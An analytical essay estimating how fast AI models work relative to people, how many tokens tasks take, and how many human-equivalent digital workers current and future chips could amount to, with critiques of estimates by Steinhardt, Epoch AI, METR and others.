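Steinhardt expected diminishing practical benefits beyond five times human speed, and one reason may be the need for human supervision. He guessed that a model of 2030 could work for several human-equivalent days before someone had to reset or redirect it. If that means three eight-hour days of work, a supervisor would have to step in about every five hours at five times human speed. At 125 times human speed, the supervisor would have to step in every 12 minutes and would soon become the bottleneck.

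Physical work imposes a similar limit. An engineer discussing Erdil's essay imagined an AI that does ten years of engine design in a day. Manufacturing a thousand candidate designs would then take a month, and testing them would take another. Ten rounds would last about 20 months, but the AI would spend only ten days of that thinking, so making it ten times faster would save just nine days.

Some customers have still paid much more for speeds above Steinhardt's median. Xie and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 normally ran at about 40 tokens a second, or nearly five times the thinking rate of 380 words a minute. Its fast mode ran at over 100 tokens a second, or 12 times the thinking rate, and was six times the price. In April 2026, the fast mode accounted for 80% of SemiAnalysis' spending on AI. When Anthropic released the more capable Opus 4.7 without a fast mode, many SemiAnalysis engineers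 refused to switch. Xie and colleagues conclude that once a model is good enough, developers prefer speed to further intelligence.

That is a direct counterexample to the view that quality always matters more than speed, but it comes from one firm of heavy users who work interactively with coding agents. The fast mode later slowed to about 70 tokens a second, 1.75 times the standard speed, which made it worse value.

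Cerebras' *Why the AI race shifted to speed* suggests, based on the same prices, that speed may be worth more than a step up in intelligence. Opus 4.6 cost 66% more than Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet 4.6, while the fast mode cost six times as much as standard Opus. Cerebras sells fast AI inference, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Prices also depend on costs, and the sixfold price did not last.

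The benefits of extra speed probably diminish, but the point where they start to diminish depends on the work. A programmer who waits for an agent after every instruction gains from 12 times human speed, while a team waiting a month for engine parts gains almost nothing.

### What counts as a conservative estimate

Forecasters often defend an uncertain number by calling it conservative, which can mean either high or low. Suppose chips produce a million tokens a second in streams of 100 tokens a second each. If a person thinks at 600 words a minute, each stream has a speed ratio of 7.5, and the total output equals the thinking of 75,000 people. At 75 words a minute, the ratio rises to 60 and the total to 600,000 people.

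The high human rate is a cautious assumption for someone who claims that AI will transform the economy, because it weakens the case for that claim. But a government that uses it to estimate how many displaced workers it may have to support could prepare for only an eighth of the actual number.

The danger of overestimating reading speed is clearer in safety planning. Suppose a company wants people to read everything that a model writes at 100 tokens a second. A planner who assumes that people read 600 words a minute would assign 7.5 reviewers to each stream. At the measured reading speed of 238 words a minute, the company would need 19, so 7.5 reviewers would leave more than half of the text unread.

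Steinhardt called his forecast of 1.8 million years of AI work "somewhat conservative", meaning low, because a company could buy more hardware after training and perhaps run ten times as many copies. He also warned that such models could carry out cyberattacks against large numbers of targets at once. For the people defending those targets, a cautious estimate would be a high one. Elsewhere, he called his lower bound pessimistic, although someone worried about those attacks might welcome that outcome.

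The same assumption can be cautious about the speed ratio and incautious about the number of workers. Under the k² rule, faster streams mean less total output, so assuming slow streams gives a low speed ratio but a high worker count, and assuming fast streams does the reverse. Forecasters can make the direction clear by writing "a low estimate of the speed ratio" or "a high estimate of the number of workers".

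## Measuring speed by finished tasks instead of words

A model that writes 12 times as fast as a person thinks will finish a task in a twelfth of the time only if it needs no more tokens than the person does. Forecasters can test this by timing both on the same task, without having to choose typing, reading or inner speech as the measure of human speed.

### Correcting the ratio for tokens per task

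For METR's software tasks that take a person an hour, Epoch AI puts GPT-5's typical use at 100,000 to 1 million tokens, compared with about 30,000 for an hour of human thinking at 380 words a minute. Suppose one such task needs 300,000 tokens and the model writes 100 a second:

- 300,000 tokens ÷ 100 tokens a second = 3,000 seconds, or 50 minutes
- 60 minutes ÷ 50 minutes = 1.2

The model writes 12 times as fast as the person thinks, but it uses ten times as many tokens, so it finishes only 1.2 times as fast. In general:

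task speed-up = speed ratio × person's tokens per task ÷ model's tokens per task

The human reference rate doesn't affect the task speed-up. If the person's speed is taken to be a typing rate of 52 words a minute, the speed ratio is 87, but the person's token count for the hour falls to 4,160. The model then uses 72 times as many tokens as the person, and 87 ÷ 72 is again 1.2. A higher human rate lowers the speed ratio and raises the person's token count by the same factor, so the two changes cancel. Forecasters who disagree about whether people think at 75 or 600 words a minute should still agree on the task speed-up if they accept the same token count for the model.

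The correction raises the ratio for translation, where GPT-5 needs relatively few tokens. Suppose a translator spends an hour on a passage that comes to 300 words in English, or about 400 tokens. Even if the model first writes 2,000 tokens of notes, it finishes in 24 seconds, which is 150 times as fast as the translator. Because the correction can raise or lower the ratio, Epoch AI combined the thinking rate with the METR token counts when it estimated that OpenAI could run about 7 million digital workers.

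### Input, cached and output tokens

The 50-minute calculation assumes that the model writes all 300,000 tokens. Epoch AI's cost estimate also treats them all as output, priced at GPT-5's output rate. By that estimate, the hour-long task costs $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for a software engineer. But most of the tokens an agent processes are usually input.

An agent works in rounds. In each round, the model takes in the whole history of the job, writes some text and calls a tool. The text and the tool's result are then added to the history. Suppose each round adds 1,000 tokens, 300 written by the model and 700 returned by the tool. After 50 rounds, the model has written 15,000 tokens but taken in 1,225,000 (0 + 1,000 + 2,000 + ... + 49,000), because each round's input includes all the earlier rounds. A job with twice as many rounds would need twice as much output but about four times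 as much input.

Providers store the results of processing earlier rounds and charge much less for this cached input. GPT-5 cost $10 per million output tokens, $1.25 per million new input tokens and 12.5 cents per million cached input tokens, according to Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* They had eight models make four attempts at each of 500 software problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports and requests from the code-sharing site GitHub.

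The agents used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a model answering a single question about code, and about 1,200 times as many as a typical conversation about code. Input accounted for most of the difference. Cached input made up the largest share of both tokens and cost at every stage of the work done by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model Bai and colleagues examined most closely.

Speed depends heavily on how many of the tokens the model reads and how many it writes. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that agents in the coding tool Cursor read about ten tokens for every one they write. At that ratio, GPT-5 would write only about 27,000 of its 300,000 tokens, which would take 4.5 minutes. Reading the other 273,000 would take another 12 seconds at 22,000 tokens a second, the rate implied by Command A+'s short delay before it answers. The model would finish the hour-long task nearly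 13 times as fast as the person. Epoch AI's essay does not give the share of input tokens in its total, so the gain of 1.2 is a low estimate that holds only if the model writes nearly all the tokens.

Cost is a poor guide to time for the same reason. Input makes up about 70% of the cost of Cursor's agents but, at the speeds above, would take only about 4% of the time the model spends reading and writing.

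Different tools may also count input differently. *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2025 paper, compared four coding agents on bugs that required changes in several separate places. The reported average input per bug was 91,800 tokens for OpenAI's Codex, 1.23 million for Google's Gemini-cli and 1.61 million for Qwen Code, but only about 800 for Claude Code. An agent can hardly find and fix such a bug after reading 800 tokens, so the Claude Code count probably leaves out cached input.

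### How much token use varies

Tasks that take people equally long can require very different numbers of tokens. Software experts had estimated how long each SWE-bench problem would take a developer. Bai and colleagues compared these estimates with the agents' token use and found a rank correlation of 0.32, where 1 means the two rankings are identical. Of the problems rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% required more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. On average, the problem that required the most tokens took about 7 million more than the one that required the fewest.

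The number of tokens a model uses can vary widely even when it repeats the same problem. The most expensive of its four attempts typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Success rates rose slightly from the cheapest attempt to the next and then levelled off. In the expensive attempts, agents often opened and edited the same files repeatedly. An agent that generates 100 tokens a second has a speed ratio of 12 even when it is repeating work without making progress.

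Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. The gap remained on the 230 problems that all eight models solved, so harder problems do not explain it. A model that writes more slowly can therefore finish first. A model that writes 30,000 tokens at 100 a second takes five minutes, while one that needs only 12,000 takes three minutes and 20 seconds at 60 a second. SemiAnalysis suggests that this could happen with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which costs five times as much per token as Claude Opus but can solve the same problem with fewer tokens.

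Token counts are not strictly comparable between models. According to The Decoder, the developer Abhishek Ray found that Claude Opus 4.7 split material from real coding sessions into about 1.3 times as many tokens as Opus 4.6. If both models write 100 tokens a second, Opus 4.7 produces about a quarter less text. METR also warns that differences in agent software and in companies' APIs can make comparisons of total token use misleading.

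The person who assigns a task can also affect how many tokens it takes. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that careful task descriptions can substantially reduce token use on some coding tasks. Asking the model to predict its token use is less helpful. When Bai and colleagues tried this, the predictions correlated with actual use at 0.39 at most, and every model tended to guess too low.

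### How long agents take

Comparing elapsed times avoids the problem of counting tokens. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that when agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people, mainly because they take fewer steps. They have to look up less, and they can often write in one go a program that a person would write and revise in stages. Many also write code much faster. METR does not publish exact times because they depend heavily on the company running the model and on the agent software.

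The finding that agents are several times faster than people is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's total of 300,000 tokens for a task that takes a person an hour. An agent four times as fast would finish in 15 minutes, and at 100 tokens a second it could write at most 90,000 tokens in that time. Both findings can be true if much of Epoch AI's total is input, or if successful attempts use fewer tokens than the total suggests.

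The result also depends on which people are timed. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, asks them to work as fast as they can and averages the times of those who succeed. These professionals are new to the task, so METR compares them to a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the project might finish in 30 minutes what takes the newcomer an hour, so an agent four times as fast as the newcomer would be only twice as fast as this person.

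Results for people working with AI are much less consistent. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites controlled experiments in which programmers with AI tools were 21% to 56% faster on isolated tasks. It also cites a study in which experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with AI tools from early 2025. These results don't measure the speed of an agent working alone, because the person's time includes writing instructions and checking the output.

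### Tasks that the models fail

Epoch AI's worker estimate and METR's comparison of elapsed times apply only to tasks the models can do. Among tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and sometimes succeeded on the rest. A speed-up calculated from the successes therefore leaves out many tasks of the same length.

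Failures use up a person's time as well as the agent's. Suppose an agent spends 15 minutes on a task that would take a person an hour, and succeeds half the time. A person then needs 10 minutes to check the result, and does the task from scratch if the agent has failed. The average time is 15 + 10 + 30 = 55 minutes, so an agent that works four times as fast as a person saves only five minutes per task. Doubling the agent's speed would reduce the average to 47.5 minutes, while raising its success rate to 90% would reduce it to 31.

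Retrying helps only with tasks where the results vary between attempts. It also takes time, because failed attempts tend to be longer than successful ones. In *Beyond Accuracy*, failed repairs used 38% more output tokens than successful ones for Qwen Code, 156% more for Codex and 233% more for Gemini-cli. Bai and colleagues suggest that models cannot reliably detect when they are unable to solve a problem, so they keep searching.

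GPT-5's results are more than a year old, and newer models succeed at much longer tasks. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could no longer reliably measure models that succeed half the time on work lasting over 16 hours. But METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. Agents do worse on messier work, so their record on these tasks probably overstates how often they would succeed in an ordinary job.

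### Waiting for tools and experiments

Faster generation cannot shorten the time a job spends waiting for something else. If *w* is the share of the person's time that stays the same, and the rest of the work becomes *s* times as fast, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (w + (1 − w) ÷ s)

The part of a job that a model can't speed up limits how much faster the whole job can get, a principle computer engineers call Amdahl's law. Suppose 40% of a job is waiting and a model does the rest 12 times as fast. The other 60% shrinks to 5% of the original time, so the whole job takes 45% as long and is about 2.2 times as fast. If the model did its part instantly, the job would still be only 2.5 times as fast.

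The table gives the overall speed-up for different amounts of waiting. The first column of results uses the task speed-up of 1.2 from the 300,000-token example, and the next two use the speed ratios for thinking and typing.

| Share of the job spent waiting | Rest 1.2 times as fast | Rest 12 times as fast | Rest 87 times as fast | Rest instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 5.7 | 9.1 | 10 |
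| 20% | 1.2 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 40% | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 60% | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

When little of the job is waiting, the total time depends heavily on whether the rest is done 1.2 or 12 times as fast. When waiting makes up 60% of the job, even an instant model is less than twice as fast as the person. The value of *s* should be the task speed-up, since a speed ratio of 12 gives the right answer only if the model and the person need the same number of tokens.

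Short waits add up when an agent calls many tools. The agent that wrote 15,000 tokens over 50 rounds spends 150 seconds writing at 100 tokens a second. If each of the 50 tool calls takes one second, the job lasts 200 seconds. At 750 tokens a second, the top speed that Cerebras advertises for GPT-5.6 Sol, the writing would take 20 seconds and the whole job would take 70. Writing 7.5 times as fast would therefore make the whole job only about 2.9 times as fast.

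Experiments can take far longer than tool calls. Suppose an AI researcher spends two hours writing code for an experiment, waits six hours for it to run and takes an hour to analyse the results. If an agent does the writing and analysis 12 times as fast, those three hours shrink to 15 minutes, and the whole cycle falls from nine hours to six and a quarter, a speed-up of about 1.4 times. Running several experiments at once would produce more results in the same six hours, but it requires more chips. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) names computing power as one of the limits on the company's progress. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the company's supply of computing power had also grown a great deal since 2025, so faster agents may not explain the whole increase.

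The formula assumes that the agent waits as long as the person does, which may be too pessimistic. Suppose a programmer's hour includes ten test runs of two minutes each. If an agent runs the same tests and does the other 40 minutes of work 12 times as fast, the job takes about 23 minutes. If it gets the code right sooner and needs only three test runs, the job takes just over nine. METR's observation that agents take fewer steps suggests that this sometimes happens. But the agents in Bai and colleagues' study that kept editing the same files may have waited longer than a person would.

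### Review by people

A person who checks an agent's work can only read at human speed. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from late 2025, METR used this limit to argue that AI was unlikely to make AI research ten times as fast within six months. At least in some areas, reviewing, correcting and understanding AI-written code in detail probably takes more than 10% of the time a person would need to write it. That alone keeps the speed-up below tenfold, however quickly the model writes. A company can get past this limit only by checking less or by having software do more of the checking.

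A study by He and colleagues covered 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, as measured by merged pull requests. These are proposed code changes that have been accepted, normally after review by colleagues. The company did not limit its developers' spending on AI tools.

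The number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this was due to AI, the researchers measured how each developer's output changed after they started using AI tools, and compared that change with their colleagues' over the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose about 12% when developers first started using AI, and the rest of the gain came as they used it more.

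If AI had made part of each developer's work 12 times as fast and left the rest alone, a 1.46-fold gain would mean that about two-thirds of the work had not sped up. This estimate is rough because a developer can run several agents at once. The count also doesn't measure how useful each change was. But he and his colleagues found that the typical pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61, so developers were not reaching the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

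The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests in total, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so the load on each reviewer doubled. These were the main changes in how the company checked its code:

| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

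The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. So the reviewers kept up mainly by giving many changes less attention. Pull requests the company labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month.

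This lighter review had no obvious effect on quality. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes were not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. But these measures could miss faults that appear only months later, or code that becomes harder to maintain. He and colleagues consider the productivity gain closer to an upper bound than to an industry average, because the company was unusually well placed to benefit. Even at this company, the gain was small and not statistically significant in code repositories created before 2022, while it was 44% in newer ones.

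### Agents' working hours at OpenAI

OpenAI measures its own use of agents by how long they run. It reports that in mid-August 2026, agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 hours for every hour of human labour. Before June, the agents had run for fewer hours in total than people worked.

This comparison does not include a speed ratio. An hour an agent spends waiting for a test to finish counts the same as an hour it spends writing code, so multiplying the 3.1 workdays by 12 would treat waiting time as writing time. It would also assume that the agents' work was correct and that they needed no more tokens than a person.

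People also had to intervene at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used AI to judge whether tasks had succeeded and to estimate how long people would have needed, so the figures are approximate. An intervention can delay a task by much longer than it takes to type. Suppose an agent can do a six-hour task in one hour but gets stuck halfway, and the researcher is in a meeting for the next 30 minutes. The task then takes an hour and a half, which makes the agent four times as fast as the person instead of six.

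Researchers can make up for such delays by running several agents at once. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), the heaviest 1% of Codex users at the company regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day by June 2026, which requires at least three agents running at the same time for part of the day. In May, 25.6% of a sample of individual users outside the company asked Codex for at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours. This figure also relies on an AI's estimates, and it counts requests whether or not the agent succeeded.

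OpenAI does not expect its overall research progress to keep pace with these measures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will fill a growing share of researchers' time as agents take over more of the work. Similarly, in the example where 40% of a job is waiting, that share rises to 89% once a model does the rest 12 times as fast.

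## From a speed ratio to a number of human-equivalent workers

To turn a model's output into a number of people, forecasters divide it by the output they assign to one person:

workers = tokens the model produces in a day ÷ tokens in one person's working day

A stream that writes 100 tokens a second around the clock produces 8.64 million tokens a day. Someone who thinks at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, so the stream counts as 36 people. The figure of 36 is the speed ratio of 12 multiplied by three, because the stream runs 24 hours a day and the person works eight. The worker count therefore depends on the same disputed human rate as the speed ratio, as well as on how many tokens the chips produce and how long people work.

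### Counts from training hardware

Training a large model takes vastly more computation than producing one token with it. A company that has just trained a model also still has the chips, and can use them to run copies. In 2023, Steinhardt used this reasoning to convert the training budget of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, into years of human thought:

- 3.1 × 10^23 operations for training ÷ 3.5 × 10^11 operations per token = 886 billion tokens
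- 886 billion tokens ÷ 500 tokens a minute = 1.77 billion minutes, or 29.5 million hours
- 29.5 million hours ÷ 8,760 hours in a year = about 3,400 years

For 2030, he expected a training run of 10^28 operations, about 33,000 times as many as GPT-3's. Under a rule called Chinchilla scaling, developers should use extra computation to increase model size and training data in equal proportion. The number of operations per token then grows only with the square root of the training total. Running the model with as many operations as its training used would therefore produce about 180 times as many tokens as the same calculation gives for GPT-3, or 620,000 years of thought. GPT-3 was also about four times too large for the computation used to train it, and correcting for this gives 2.5 million years.

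Steinhardt lowered this to 1.8 million because developers might run out of text to train on. His middle range was 400,000 to 10 million. His steps do not quite lead to 1.8 million. He describes his central estimate as a hundredfold increase over GPT-3, which gives 340,000 years, or 1.36 million when multiplied by the factor of four.

Davidson calculated how many copies of GPT-4 OpenAI could run at once, in Planned Obsolescence's *Continuous doesn't mean slow*:

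- 3 × 10^25 operations for training, spread over four months = 3 × 10^18 a second
- 3 × 10^18 ÷ 10^12 operations per token = 3 million tokens a second
- 3 million ÷ 10 tokens a second for each copy = 300,000 copies

Davidson then supposed that GPT-5 and GPT-6 would each have ten times as many weights and ten times as much training data as the model before. Each step multiplies the training compute by 100 but the compute per token by only 10, so the number of copies grows tenfold, to 3 million and then 30 million.

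He compared people only with a future AI that accomplishes as much with each token as a human expert does in a tenth of a second, and did not claim that GPT-4 could do the work of 300,000 people. Defining the AI this way removes the need to correct for the number of tokens each task takes, but leaves open when such an AI will exist.

Participants in BlueDot Impact's AI safety course tried several methods of estimating how many copies of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) its developer could run. By AGI they meant an AI that can do virtually anything a human professional can. Their results for 2030 were:

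| Assumption | Copies in 2030 |
|---|---|
| The cost per token rises as fast as the training budget | 7,800 to 90,000 |
| Each AGI needs as much computing power as a human brain | 22 million |
| A company owns about 100 million chips, each running a model 100 times the size of GPT-4 | 20 million to 225 million |
| The cost per token stays the same | 6.1 billion |

Ranges within a row reflect the choice of human rate, from typing at 52 words a minute to thinking at ten words a second. The much larger differences between rows come mainly from assumptions about the future cost per token. The lowest row multiplies ChatGPT's output in 2024, about 9 million tokens a second, by the expected 9,000-fold growth in training budgets. If the cost per token grew by the same factor, the number of copies would not grow. The participants considered that assumption the least plausible and put the likely number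 of copies between tens of thousands and hundreds of millions.

### Calendar years and working years

Steinhardt's 3,400 years are calendar years of thinking day and night. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so the same 29.5 million hours are about 14,800 working years. His 1.8 million years for 2030 become 7.9 million working years. Comparing his figures directly with a company's staff therefore understates the amount of work by a factor of more than four.

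Rose Hadshar made this conversion to show how much work 1.8 million years represents. Steinhardt expected the AI to do this work in 2.4 months by running at five times human speed. A person working eight hours a day, five days a week and 50 weeks a year works 400 hours in that time. Matching the AI's 15.8 billion hours would therefore take about 40 million people, more than the world's software engineers (around 30 million) and slightly fewer than Germany's labour force (44 million). Without the conversion, the answer would have been 9 million people.

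She also compared Steinhardt's forecast for learning with the time people spend studying and working. He expected at least a million copies to learn in parallel at human speed, which he rounded to 2,500 years of learning a day. Hadshar estimated that each day the world's PhD students together study for a little over 8,000 years, Amazon's employees work for about 900 and AI researchers work for nearly 200. The copies would therefore do about a third as much learning as all PhD students and more than ten times as much as all AI researchers. She wrote that they would do thousands of times the daily work of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined, but her figures for the three companies add up to about 2.7 years a day, so the ratio is roughly 900.

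### Copies multiplied by speed in *AI 2027*

Multiplying the number of copies in Dean's forecast by their speed gives the equivalent number of people thinking at human speed. For early 2027, 300,000 copies at 17 times human speed are equivalent to about 5 million people. For late 2027, his detailed table gives about 19 million (600,000 copies at 32 times human speed), while his summary gives 50 million (1 million copies at 50 times).

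The 50 million human-equivalent workers think without stopping, so they correspond to 210 million employees working 40-hour weeks. The company in the scenario would run all of them on 6% of its computing power.

### Epoch AI's seven million digital workers

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many digital workers OpenAI could deploy on tasks its models could already do. It calculated the company's daily token output in two ways. The first method used computing capacity. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100 chips for running models, which could do around 10^25 operations a day after allowing for heavy underuse. At 100 billion to 600 billion operations per token for GPT-5, that is roughly 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens. The second method used ChatGPT's message volume, which was about 4 billion a day. At 4,000 tokens per message, and adding a quarter for other companies' use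 of the model, that is 20 trillion tokens. Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion.

At 240,000 tokens per person per day, 19 trillion tokens a day are equivalent to about 80 million workers. Epoch AI based its other estimate on the 100,000 to 1 million tokens that GPT-5 uses to do an hour of human work on METR's tasks. An eight-hour working day would therefore take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers. The combined estimate had a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

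The table divides the same 19 trillion tokens by other possible working days.

| What counts as one person's eight-hour day | Tokens | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Typing at 52 words a minute | 33,000 | 570 million |
| Inner monologue at 75 words a minute | 48,000 | 400 million |
| Silent reading at 238 words a minute | 152,000 | 125 million |
| Inner speech at 380 words a minute | 240,000 | 80 million |
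| Ten words a second | 384,000 | 50 million |
| GPT-5 on METR's tasks, low token use | 800,000 | 24 million |
| A stream of 100 tokens a second | 2.9 million | 6.6 million |
| GPT-5 on METR's tasks, high token use | 8 million | 2.4 million |

The highest count is about 240 times the lowest, although the chips and their output are the same. Differences between the human rates alone account for a factor of 11. Using tokens per task avoids those differences but introduces another factor of ten, because GPT-5's token use varies so much.

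The numerator and denominator should also count the same kind of token. The 19 trillion tokens are all output from GPT-5, while figures for agents often include input. Milkweed's *Compute as People* cites RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks. Agents in RE-Bench wrote about 499,000 tokens in an average eight-hour run but took in 29 million. If such a run were worth a day of an expert's work, 19 trillion output tokens would equal 38 million workers. Including the input in the denominator would reduce this to about 640,000.

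This makes some newer benchmarks hard to use. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large-scale inference* proposes tracking whether future systems can stay between the low millions and low tens of millions of tokens per human workday. OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens would equal 9.5 million workers at 2 million tokens per workday, or 950,000 workers at 20 million. But if the per-workday figures include input tokens, OpenAI's input tokens should be added to the 19 trillion, which would raise both worker counts.

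### Estimates for the whole world

The counts based on training budgets assume that a developer runs the model only on the chips it used for training. A commenter on the BlueDot participants' estimate thought this was too narrow, because a company whose AI could do any remote job could turn computing power directly into revenue and so outbid almost everyone for rented chips. If several companies had such an AI, they would bid against each other, but the chips would run AI workers whoever won.

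Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 how many tokens the world could produce if every Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chip sold by the end of 2025 ran the open model Kimi K2.6. These chips make up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. The estimate depends strongly on how much text the model has to read for each reply. The last two columns of the table show the results as numbers of human-equivalent workers, first at 240,000 tokens a day per worker and then based on GPT-5's token use on METR's tasks.

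| Input tokens for a 1,000-token reply | Output tokens a second | Workers at thinking speed | Workers by METR's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 7.2 billion | 216 million to 2.2 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 2.2 billion | 65 million to 650 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 180 million | 5.4 million to 54 million |

The highest figure is close to the world's population, but it assumes short inputs, which are typical of chatbots. Agents that do long jobs read far more, so the lower rows are a better guide to how many workers the chips could replace. Kimi may also need more or fewer tokens per task than GPT-5.

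Meta's employees already use tokens on this scale. Epoch AI calculates from press reports that the company's 85,000 employees each used around 1 million output tokens a day. Measured by thinking speed, that output equals four digital workers per employee, or about 350,000 in total. Measured by METR's tasks, it equals between 0.125 and 1.25 workers per employee. Meta's token use alone does not show which estimate is closer, since employees can use tokens on work that nobody needs.

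Other estimates are based on the number of agents instead of tokens. Li and Bye's estimate of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees corresponds to 33 million to 171 million agents running at once on leading models. According to Epoch AI, the same chips could run billions of agents with efficient open models.

01.me estimated that there were 6.8 million digital employees worldwide in early 2026. It assumed that 3.6 million chips were available for running models and that each group of eight could keep 15 streams going at 100 tokens a second. It checked this against the industry's revenue, about $90 billion a year, and got a similar 5 million to 9 million for leading models. But the revenue method counts 160 hours of tokens a month as one employee, while the chip method counts a stream that runs nonstop as one employee. Unless the chips are idle outside office hours, the chip method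 should give about 29 million.

A similar problem affects Milkweed's estimate. Milkweed calculated from METR's data that $80 of model use replaces about 13 hours of human labour, or $6 an hour. That is about half the price of renting an H100 for an hour, so the world's 4 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2024 could do 8 million hours of human work every hour. Milkweed compared this with about 1 billion knowledge workers and concluded that AI could replace about 1% of them. Since those people work only 40 of the 168 hours in a week, the share is closer to 3.4%. The estimate may still be low, because the price of using a model includes the seller's profit as well as the cost of the chips.

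### Dividing by the computing power of a brain

Forecasters can also estimate the number of workers without using tokens. If a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, it does 8.64 × 10^19 in a day. Dividing OpenAI's 10^25 operations a day by this figure gives 116,000 workers, which Epoch AI rounds to 100,000.

Epoch AI describes this as about 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its published figures do not support that. They are 7 million and 80 million, which are 70 and 800 times 100,000. A 500-fold gap would require an estimate of about 50 million. The essay's abstract includes the phrase "tens of millions" of digital workers, so the comparison may be left over from an earlier version of the calculation.

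The comparison also mixes different working hours. The 116,000 brains run all day, while the digital workers in the other estimates work eight hours. If the brains also worked eight hours a day, the brain-based figure would rise to about 350,000. The estimate of 7 million would then be only 20 times as large, and the estimate of 80 million about 230 times.

That remaining factor of 230 arises because, by these figures, a brain uses at least 200 times as many operations per token as GPT-5. GPT-5 can already do some human tasks with far fewer operations, which suggests that the brain method gives too few workers for those tasks. But this is weak evidence about tasks that no model can do, which might need much more computation per token.

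### Counting speed and copies only once

Whether to multiply a count by the speed ratio depends on what the count already includes. The table's factor for hours converts output that continues all week into the work of people on a 40-hour week.

| Starting figure | Already includes | Multiply by |
|---|---|---|
| Streams running at once | Copies | Speed ratio, then 4.2 for hours |
| Tokens a second ÷ a person's tokens a second | Copies and speed | 4.2 for hours |
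| Tokens a day ÷ a person's tokens in an eight-hour day | Copies, speed and running at night | 1.4 for weekends |

If 1,000 streams each run at 12 times human speed, they equal 12,000 people thinking at the same time, or about 50,000 full-time employees. Dividing the streams' daily tokens by one person's gives 36,000, and multiplying that by 1.4 to account for weekends also gives about 50,000. Multiplying the 36,000 by 12 would count the AI's speed twice and give 432,000.

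Amodei expected millions of instances at 10 to 100 times human speed. An instance is one running copy of a model, so we can multiply the number of instances by their speed, and a million instances would equal 10 million to 100 million people at work. Aschenbrenner expected perhaps 100 million "human-equivalents", and soon afterwards ten times human speed or more. His figure may already include speed, so multiplying it by ten could count speed twice. The total also would not rise to a billion if a company got faster copies by running fewer of them.

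The BlueDot participants avoided this mistake. They left out the tenfold speed advantage that Davidson had listed for AI workers, because dividing tokens per second by a human rate already accounts for it. They kept a factor of three for working around the clock, which their calculation had not included.

01.me suggests that its 6.8 million digital employees could match 68 million to 680 million people in code and documents, because each may be 10 to 100 times as productive as a person working without AI. One reason it gives is that AI can work in parallel. But it counts each stream as one digital employee, so if some of the extra productivity comes from running several streams at once, those streams are already among the 6.8 million. For work done by clicking through ordinary desktop software, it expects no advantage, since agents take 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as people.

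Hours of agent work need similar care, because they can include waiting. The heaviest Codex users at OpenAI run 60 hours of agent work a day, which equals 7.5 eight-hour shifts. Counting by tokens would give 90 workers, but only if the agents wrote 100 tokens a second throughout.

Correcting for tokens per task can go wrong too. The BlueDot participants used a number for capability per token, where 0.1 means that the AI needs ten tokens to do what a person does with one. They printed the formula as:

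population = compute ÷ (inference per AGI × capability per token)

This formula divides by capability, so a less capable AI counts as a larger workforce. Lowering capability from 1 to 0.1 would raise one of the paper's estimates for 2030 from 49.5 million to 495 million. The paper's table correctly lowers it to 4.95 million instead, so the capability term belongs in the numerator. GPT-5's token use on METR's tasks implies a capability per token of about 0.03 to 0.3. Multiplying the 80 million workers by these values gives 2.4 million to 24 million again.

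### Forecasts of economic growth

Growth forecasts treat the count as an addition to the labour force. Seven million digital workers would be more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, which has 2.1 million. But the world's working population is hundreds of times larger than 7 million so, as Epoch AI notes, that would be too few to cause explosive growth even if AI could do every job. A hundred million AI workers as productive as the average American would come close to doubling the US full-time workforce, which was 135 million in 2024.

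The number of chips is growing quickly enough to change this within a few years. Epoch AI expects the world's capacity to produce tokens with a given model to grow 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, 7 million human-equivalent workers would become 935 million in four years, about the number of knowledge workers today. Milkweed expected running costs to keep falling at least tenfold a year, which would take AI from the equivalent of 1% of knowledge workers in 2025 to 100% in 2027.

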